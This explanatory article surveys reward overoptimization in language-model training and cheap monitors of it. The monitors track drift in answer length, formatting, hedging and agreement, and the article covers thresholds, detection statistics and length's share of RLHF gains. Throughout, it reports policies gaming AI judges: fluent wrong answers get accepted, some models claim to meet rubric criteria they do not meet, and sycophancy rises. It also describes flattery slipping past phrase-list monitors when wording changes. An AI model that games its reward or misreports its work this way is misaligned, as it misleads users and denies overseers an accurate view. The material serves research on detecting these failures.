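# Length, formatting and sycophancy drift as cheap monitors of reward overoptimization

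## What is reward overoptimization, and why watch it through surface features?

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers keep training a language model to raise a score after higher scores have stopped meaning better answers. The score is a rough proxy for something harder to measure, usually careful human judgment. The score and the quality of the answers tend to rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while quality stalls or drops. Researchers often classify this as "reward hacking" and explain it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

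In much of today's training, another language model acts as a judge and scores the answers. This makes scores easy to get, but it doesn't make real quality easier to check. One response is to track how long the answers get during training, how many bullet points they contain, and how often they hedge or tell users they are right. Whether these counts give a usable warning of overoptimization is an empirical question.

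### Training from preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. It begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good human answers. This supervised stage produces a model that follows instructions reasonably well and serves as the baseline for later stages.

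The next step is to collect preference labels. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one, because this is much easier than writing an ideal response. The annotators can be people or an AI judge. An AI judge costs far less, but it passes its biases on to any model that learns from the labels.

Those labels train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

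P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the network until its score differences fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The fit doesn't depend on why the winning answers won, so if longer answers won more often, a network that scores answers partly by length will fit much of the data.

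Some developers have a judge score responses directly instead of using a separate reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a judge that writes out its assessment, and that the model being trained acts as this judge. It also reports that Kimi K3 ranks candidate answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

The last stage is optimization. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it is trained to increase is called the proxy reward. Three algorithms come up often. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses, scores them and makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses, while limiting the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group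 average. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from a reference model, normally the supervised one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses, and its units are called nats. It is zero if the policy still matches the reference. If the policy stopped giving half of its old responses (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty subtracts some multiple of the divergence from the reward.

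### Proxy reward and gold reward

The classic measurement of overoptimization is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its score, the gold reward, as real quality. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

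They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the output away from the original model, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so the two methods can share an axis. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted were:

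- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how fast that improvement declines. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice the ideal distance loses the whole gain. For illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.2 put the peak at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, a level best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

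These formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the second cannot hold at the origin, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, meaning a gentler decline. The proxy score kept rising during the decline.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can explain why true quality improves less than the proxy score, but not why the gold curve turns over. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus such noise, and true quality is also normally distributed. Picking the highest proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy score times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), so with equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. That fraction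 stays the same however hard one selects, so expected true quality keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to optimization pushing the policy toward responses unlike any in the preference data, where the proxy's scores no longer track quality. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit, though past some length they are no longer better. Or length and quality may be correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case the policy can add the length and leave out the information. In a footnote, they report that optimized policies in other experiments did produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

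In their runs, gold reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### Does the curve survive with AI judges?

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the study of overoptimization to DPO and related methods, so the lack of a separate reward model is no protection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a model can safely move from its starting point given the amount of preference data. With M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, moving further adds risk without improvement.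 More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with language models as judges. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard, and smaller judges were trained on its scores. When these smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

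*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) suggests that testing the judge beforehand may not prevent these problems. In creative writing, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak gold rating (an Elo score computed from pairwise wins) in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The gold evaluator was itself a model trained on Reddit votes, so these ratings don't directly measure literary merit.

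The exception is *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which studied small models trained on school mathematics against judges that never saw the reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04, while the judges accepted more and more answers. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% as accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A weak training recipe may explain some of this, since the smaller policy did not detectably improve even when rewarded for true correctness. The larger policy did improve with that reward, by about 5 points, so the judge was the problem for at least that policy. Stopping at peak accuracy helps little if accuracy is highest before training starts.

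### The view from inside a training run

All of these experiments have a gold score because researchers built one or had an answer key. An ordinary training run on open-ended requests has neither. Human evaluation arrives late and in small amounts, and the developer watches the proxy score day to day. That score rises whether the answers have improved or the policy has found something the judge overrates.

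*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose score from an LLM judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it imitated wording the judge was sensitive to. From the score alone, this looked like progress. The best-known public failure was similar. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that endorsed nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Offline benchmarks had looked good and test users preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy.

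A surface feature is any property of a text that a program can count without judging the content, such as the number of words, headers, bullet points or stock phrases. The training run already generates the responses, so a short script can measure these features at every step without labels or a second model. A surface monitor is a running measurement of these features combined with an alarm.

Developers usually log KL divergence as well, which takes nearly as little compute. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not which behaviors have changed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL. A count of agreement phrases tracks an identifiable behavior.

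The hypothesis under test is that exploitation (behavior that raises the judge's score without raising quality) first appears as drift, a sustained change in some surface feature from its value before reinforcement learning, on the same prompts. This is plausible because a reward model reduces many qualities to one number, and crude correlates of quality, such as length and a deferential tone, survive that reduction best. They are also easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so an optimizer that follows the steepest available path should find them early. Much of the measured gain from preference training is in fact due to length.

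However, the easiest exploit may not be a visible one. In one of the mathematics pairings, Wang found that the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, against 183 for the rest. They were fluent solutions with a mistake in them, and comparing lengths would not have exposed them. Length can also raise false alarms, because answers sometimes grow longer when they get better. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires counting how often drift and exploitation coincide.

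### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever average response length is more than 20% above its starting value. We apply it to 100 checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), and we know from a gold standard which ones show exploitation. The counts below are invented.

| | Exploitation | No exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 | 76 |
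| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of exploited checkpoints that set off the alarm, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73, and it is low if either of them is low. The false alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of checkpoints without exploitation that set off the alarm, here 8 of 80, or 0.10.

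Precision depends heavily on how common exploitation is. If only 2% of checkpoints show exploitation, a monitor with the same 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate catches 16 of the 20 bad checkpoints in every 1,000 and flags 98 of the 980 good ones. Its precision drops to 0.14. A monitor that does well on a test set where half the checkpoints show exploitation may therefore be close to useless on a run where exploitation is rare.

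All these figures also change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the need to choose one by measuring how well the readings rank the checkpoints. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen exploited checkpoint has a higher reading than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the particular threshold someone has to use. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models as detectors of reward hacking, the best models reached an AUROC of 0.96. The weakest reached 0.817 but flagged 35% of the clean examples at the common threshold.

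Lead time is the number of training steps by which the alarm comes before onset, the step at which exploitation begins to grow. It is negative if the alarm comes late. Lead time is the most important figure for a warning, but it depends on how onset is defined. Wang measures how far the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts has risen from its starting value, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and accepts 60% now, the value is 0.5, because the share has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Onset is the first step at which this value stays above a chosen threshold for two consecutive five-step windows. For the smaller policy against the strongest of the main judges, the estimated onset was about step 49 with a threshold of 0.3 and about step 192 with a threshold of 0.5. An alarm at step 100 would therefore be about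 50 steps late with the first threshold and about 90 steps early with the second, even though the monitor is the same.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the first and last checkpoints confuses when a shortcut becomes obvious with when it first emerges. The paper says a convincing claim about onset needs a baseline where the shortcut is weak or absent, a period where it rises sharply, and evidence that the reward continues afterwards.

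## How are length, formatting, hedging and agreement tracked during training?

To work out when a change began, a developer using a basic monitor collects the supervised model's answers to a set of prompts as a baseline, then collects answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint. A script measures length, formatting, hedging and agreement in the answers, and an alarm rule flags changes for a person to review.

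### Setting up the monitor

The prompts should stay the same for the whole run and be kept out of the training data. Training batches can be measured at every step without generating extra responses, but their mix of prompts changes, so a batch with many essay requests will look like drift. A few hundred prompts are enough for most purposes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 500 prompts at eight checkpoints and found that average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

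Whether response length appears to rise or fall during training can depend on the prompts used to measure it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, trained a small model on problems with checkable answers, then measured its responses to two sets of open-ended requests. The median response fell from 668 tokens to about 440 on AlpacaEval but rose from 613 to about 740 on Arena-Hard. The decoding settings also differed between the two benchmarks, and a monitor has to keep those constant too.

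The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The training library verl samples at temperature 1.0 during training, according to its Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics, *训练配置参数与指标说明*. For validation, it defaults to one response per prompt and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy answers are easy to reproduce, but they can give a wrong estimate of how common a habit is. If a policy would open with a compliment 40% of the time, greedy decoding might produce the compliment on every prompt or on none. Sampling at the training temperature avoids this problem.

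Drift should be measured as the change from the model that enters reinforcement learning, because that model may already have the habits being tracked. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of responses containing bold text or lists on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The starting model already used both heavily, and DPO increased their use with all four reward models tested, including one that the researchers had not deliberately biased.

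Tracking these features takes little extra compute. Yin and colleagues generated 1,024 responses per training step. At that rate, measuring the features on 500 prompts every ten steps adds about 5% to the number of responses generated.

### The measures

In the table, N is the number of responses in a reading, and "words" means the total across all of them.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean length | total tokens / N |
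| 95th-percentile length | the length that 95% of responses do not exceed |
| Truncation rate | responses that hit the token limit / N |
| Markdown density | 100 × (headers + bullets + bold spans) / words |
| Hedge rate | 100 × hedging phrases / words |
| Agreement rate | 100 × agreement markers / words |
| Shared-opening rate | responses with the most common first three words / N |
| Length–reward correlation | correlation of length with proxy reward among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts |

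Length needs more than one row because the mean can fall even when typical responses get longer. When Yin and colleagues trained their model on chat prompts with a reward model, its mean response length on Arena-Hard fell from 1,444 tokens to 1,062, while the median rose from 613 to 970. The mean fell because the share of responses cut off at the 4,096-token limit dropped from 25.6% to 1.4%. Among responses that finished, the mean rose from roughly 530 tokens to 1,020. This is an extreme case, since the starting model had no supervised fine-tuning and often failed to stop.

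The 95th percentile of response length shows growth in the longest answers that the median misses. Once more than 5% of responses hit the length limit, it equals the limit and stops being useful. A high truncation rate also makes the other measures unreliable, because they can't account for the missing text. According to verl, a truncation rate above 10% often means the limit is cutting off too much.

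Rates per hundred words allow comparison between long and short answers, but they dilute anything that occurs once per answer. If every response opens with "Great question" and the average response grows from 100 words to 200, the agreement rate halves, although users see the phrase as often as before. The share of responses with at least one marker, which Zhang and colleagues recorded for bold text and lists, is therefore worth recording too. However, that share can rise just because longer answers have more room for a marker.

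### What developers already record

Three training libraries already report response length. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a trainer in the TRL library, lists the mean, minimum and maximum length, the same three figures for responses that finished, and the truncation rate. verl records the mean, minimum and maximum length and the truncation rate, and swift's documentation lists the same four measures. The TRL and verl lists don't include percentiles or counts of markdown, hedging, agreement or repeated openings, so developers have to write the code for those themselves. verl can save the responses from each training step for later counting, but only if the user specifies a folder.

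TRL records KL divergence only when the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default. A developer who accepts the defaults will have a length curve but no measure of overall distance from the reference model.

Published accounts of training mostly discuss length, and they interpret increases in opposite ways. The DeepSeek-R1 report, quoted in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), treated steadily rising length as a sign that the model was learning to reason through harder problems. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025) says length could "rapidly increase" when a generative reward model supplied the score. Nvidia treated this as redundancy and added a bonus for shorter answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a rise from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO as severe reward hacking. Both interpretations may be right, because DeepSeek's came from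 reasoning problems and the other two reports' came from preference training.

Developers tend to count stylistic habits after somebody complains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit that no training metric had flagged. When users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

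### Phrase lists, classifiers and model raters

A phrase list is the easiest way to count hedges or agreement markers, and anyone can read it to see what it counts. However, it matches words regardless of meaning, so a list that includes "may" would count "You may start now" as a hedge. It also misses any wording that isn't on the list. OpenAI ran into both problems with creature names. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a search of the training data found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a list of goblins and gremlins would have missed.

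Keyword lists work best when researchers already know which phrases to look for. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some models learned to claim that they had met the criteria instead of meeting them. At step 600, a keyword and phrase list flagged 75.2% of responses from one training recipe and 1.7% from another. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the first recipe's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of about 0.57 per flagged response, and the second's barely changed. An ordinary list of hedges and compliments would probably have missed these claims.

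A trained classifier can use the surrounding sentence, so it can learn that "you may start now" grants permission. It takes little compute to run, but someone has to label examples first, and it is most reliable on text that resembles them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a mismatch between a lie detector's training data and the data it later screened could raise its false alarm rate to impractical levels. That detector used a model's internal activations rather than its wording, but a style classifier faces a similar risk because reinforcement learning changes the text it classifies.

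A language-model rater can follow a written definition and recognize a compliment in unfamiliar words. This takes one model call for each response or batch of responses. Rating responses one at a time for 500 prompts at 40 checkpoints would take 20,000 calls.

Raters also make systematic mistakes. Yin and colleagues asked a rater to sort wrong mathematics answers into formatting errors and reasoning errors. The rater classified almost every response without a readable final answer as a formatting error, even when the response was degenerate text. The researchers had to add two correction rules and check the remaining formatting errors by hand.

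A monitor with a steady error rate can still detect drift, though it may misstate the size. Suppose a phrase list catches 60% of the responses that flatter the user and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If true flattery rises from 10% to 30% of responses, the flagged share rises from 10.5% to 21.5%, which is about half the real increase. An error rate that changes during training is more dangerous because it can hide drift. If the policy swaps "great question" for "what a thoughtful thing to ask", the flagged share falls while the flattery continues. A person should therefore reread a sample of responses from time to time, and the developer should keep the same version of any classifier or rater for the whole run.

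### How small a change can 500 prompts detect?

Suppose the supervised model and the current checkpoint each respond once to the same 500 prompts. The checkpoint's responses are 30 tokens longer on average, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. The standard error, which measures how far that average would typically vary by chance, is 100/√500, or about 4.5 tokens. The increase is therefore about 6.7 standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance.

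Much of this sensitivity comes from using the same prompts twice. If the developer instead compared two separate sets of 500 prompts, and response lengths within each set had a standard deviation of 250 tokens, the standard error would be about 16 tokens. The same 30-token rise would then be only 1.9 standard errors.

Drift is easy to detect but hard to interpret. If the average answer had 300 tokens, a 30-token rise is a 10% increase that many users would never notice. An alarm rule therefore needs one threshold to rule out chance and another to decide whether the change is large enough to matter. For the second, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a guide for practitioners, offers a rule of thumb: investigate any change of more than 30% in mean length or more than 50% in length variance, relative to the supervised model. The guide also says that shifts in length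 often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, which would make length a very good early warning if the claim held up in tests.

The threshold for flagging a change has to account for the number of comparisons. Tracking eight measures at 40 checkpoints makes 320 comparisons, and about 15 of them would exceed two standard errors even if nothing had changed. A threshold of four standard errors would produce a false alarm in roughly one run out of 50. Requiring a change to persist for two checkpoints also helps, but less than it seems, because every comparison uses the same baseline. If the baseline answers happen to be unusually short, every later checkpoint looks long. Sampling several baseline responses per prompt reduces this problem.

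A reasonable rule might therefore be to flag a change in length only if it is at least four standard errors and at least 20% of the baseline at two consecutive checkpoints. The rule should cover both increases and decreases, because an alarm set only for growth would miss a collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), average length fell almost to zero under ordinary GRPO, and it grew out of control with the paper's own rubric reward and no length penalty.

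### Changes that an average hides

Suppose that 50 of the 500 prompts ask for personal advice, and that answers to those grow by 150 tokens while the rest stay the same length. The overall average rises by only 15 tokens, or 5% of a 300-token baseline, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Among the 50 advice prompts, if the differences again have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the standard error is about 14 tokens, so the 150-token rise is more than ten standard errors. If answers to another 50 prompts shrank by 150 tokens, the overall average would not change.

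The remedy is to label the prompts by type beforehand and apply the alarm to each group. But this requires more comparisons, and smaller groups give noisier averages. With 50 prompts, a change has to reach about 57 tokens to pass four standard errors, compared with 18 for the full set.

The rise in ChatGPT's goblin mentions was a concentrated change of this kind. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. OpenAI used this split to trace the cause to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. But when OpenAI tracked mentions over training with and without the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The group with the highest count is a good place to look for a cause, but the other groups are not a clean control, because habits learned on one kind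 of prompt can spread to others.

### Correlation with reward

Drift describes how the policy's answers have changed. The length–reward correlation describes what the judge pays for. For several responses to the same prompt, with lengths L and proxy rewards R, it is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(L − mean L)(R − mean R) / √(Σ(L − mean L)² × Σ(R − mean R)²)

The correlation r between length and reward, computed separately for each prompt, runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that longer responses tended to score higher. The monitor's reading is the average of r over prompts, excluding those where every response has the same length or the same reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a within-batch version of r to study reward models. Prompts are kept separate because a hard one may draw long answers and low scores, and pooling it with easy ones could hide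 a judge's preference for longer answers on both.

GRPO shows how the correlation turns into drift. Let A be how far a response's reward lies above the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Imagine an update that multiplies the probability of each response in the group by 1 + ηA, for some small number η. The expected length then changes by

η × r × s

where s is the standard deviation of length within the group. With r = 0.3, s = 80 tokens and η = 0.1, the average answer grows by 2.4 tokens per update, or 120 tokens over 50 updates if nothing else changes. Real updates adjust the probabilities of tokens and also affect other prompts, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows why the correlation can be high before length has moved much.

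The formula also shows how the correlation can exist without drift. If all the responses have nearly the same length, s is close to zero and the policy has no noticeably longer answers to favor. A KL penalty can also keep length stable while the judge still scores long answers higher. Later in training, the correlation may fade because every response is already long, and a developer who checked only then would see a large drift without the correlation that explains it. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a later installment of the same guide, recommends tracking the spread of lengths within each group alongside the correlation, and comparing the rewards of truncated and finished responses.

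Length can also drift when the judge has no preference about it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) separates changes driven by the reward from changes driven by the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response. If a 200-token answer and an 800-token answer receive the same penalty, each token in the longer answer gets a quarter as much of it. Because long failures are penalized less per token, responses can grow longer. Hugging Face documents this bias and offers alternative losses that reduce or remove it. Training data also affects length. In one experiment in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, length collapsed when the model trained on one dataset and grew when the researchers added a second, with the same algorithm.

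A correlation between length and score computed across checkpoints mixes any direct relation between them with changes in both over training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which combined data from 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer responses satisfied more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to performance on criteria that required something to be absent. Length and scores both rose during training, so part of the correlation may reflect only shared timing, and the paper makes no causal claim.

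The same comparison works for any feature a script can count. OpenAI compared the rewards of reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards of outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI needed this comparison to identify which reward was responsible, because the rise in mentions had shown only that the models were changing.

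## How much of the measured gain from RLHF comes from length?

In the best-known estimate for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for 47% to 98% of the rise in reward, depending on the dataset. Researchers still cite the result in broad terms. For example, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes length as explaining most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat models. Experiments on newer models don't support such a large share as a general rule, although answers still get much longer in many of them.

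### Splitting the reward gain

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labeled comparisons between long answers to questions. Stack Exchange has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under instructions designed to make one reply in each pair more helpful than the other.

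PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The non-length reward gain is the rise in reward among answers of similar length. It is calculated by sorting the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide, then averaging the rise in mean reward within each bucket, giving more weight to buckets with more answers.

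Here is an invented case with 100 answers from each model and only two occupied buckets:

| Length | Supervised model | After PPO | Rise in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 answers, mean reward 1.0 | 20 answers, mean reward 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 answers, mean reward 2.0 | 80 answers, mean reward 2.1 | 0.1 |

The overall mean reward rises from 1.20 to 1.92, a gain of 0.72. Each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so the non-length gain is the simple average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15, which is 21% of the total gain. The other 0.57 comes from moving answers into the longer bucket, where rewards were already higher.

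In the real experiments, the non-length share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack Exchange and 27.2% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because answers there grew so much that few buckets held answers from both models, and a bucket with only one model's answers has no rise to measure. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share on WebGPT rose to 15.1%, but the total gain was only 0.20, down from 0.82. With the stronger penalty, the non-length share was 56.5% on Stack Exchange and 19.1% on RLCD.

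Stack Exchange may be the exception because its answers started close to the length limit. PPO could not lengthen them much, so a larger part of any gain had to come from something other than length.

### Training on length alone

These shares describe the proxy reward. To study judged quality, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

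An answer of the target length scores 1, and one half that long scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. As a further comparison, the researchers sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest, with no extra training. AI annotators compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the supervised model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

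| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the length-only reward, a one-line formula, did about as well on all three datasets as the reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

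But on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than length-only training did, and those answers won only about half the time. The annotators therefore can't simply have been choosing the longer answer, and length-only training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under the supervised model, so the penalty would discourage it and favor adding descriptive detail to reach the target length. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers got longer still and won less often. On Stack Exchange, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

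So the win-rate gain did not depend on what the reward model had learned about content. It is less clear how much of the gain came from length itself, and selecting long answers reproduced nearly all of it only on Stack Exchange.

### How a slight tilt in the labels became a strong preference

The preference labels favored longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% on RLCD. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

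Singhal and colleagues tested whether imbalance in the labels caused the correlation between reward and length. They discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference, then trained new reward models. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy on held-out labels fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little except length. On Stack Exchange the correlation also disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that model could learn features other than length. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

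They also tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked confidently but incorrectly. This suggests that length was the easiest pattern to find in data that the model mostly couldn't learn from. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain.

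Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. When the researchers trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. We would expect this if the labels drive the change in length, because refusals are short and usually harmless.

DPO also lengthened answers on all three helpfulness datasets, for example from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) suggests why. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, pairs with a longer preferred answer had a larger loss during DPO training than pairs with a shorter one, so they influenced the updates more and the policy learned to write longer answers.

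### What the buckets can't separate

Comparing answers of equal length doesn't isolate the causal effect of length, because training also changes how long answers are. Suppose PPO teaches a model to add a useful 40-token warning to its medical answers. Each improved answer moves up two length buckets. The calculation then compares it with supervised answers that were already that long, and so counts the benefit of the warning as an effect of length.

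*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It splits judged quality into desirability, which covers length-independent properties such as reliability, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to rise with length. If this is right, some of the gain that the buckets assign to length comes from information that readers want. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, provides practical evidence that longer answers can be useful. It found that ordinary DPO beat a version with a length penalty, particularly on mathematics and coding.

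The method can also err in the other direction and overstate the gain from better answers. If a policy learns to add flattering phrases or headers that the reward model scores highly, without making answers longer, the extra reward counts as non-length gain. The 53.4% on Stack Exchange may therefore include reward for flattery and formatting as well as for better answers.

Separately, the win rates may be biased toward longer answers. They came from 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favor length. People often do too, so human annotators would not necessarily have settled the question.

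### Estimating the effect by regression

Two public leaderboards now correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval asks an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(D / s) + instruction term

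D is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function flattens out at large values, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

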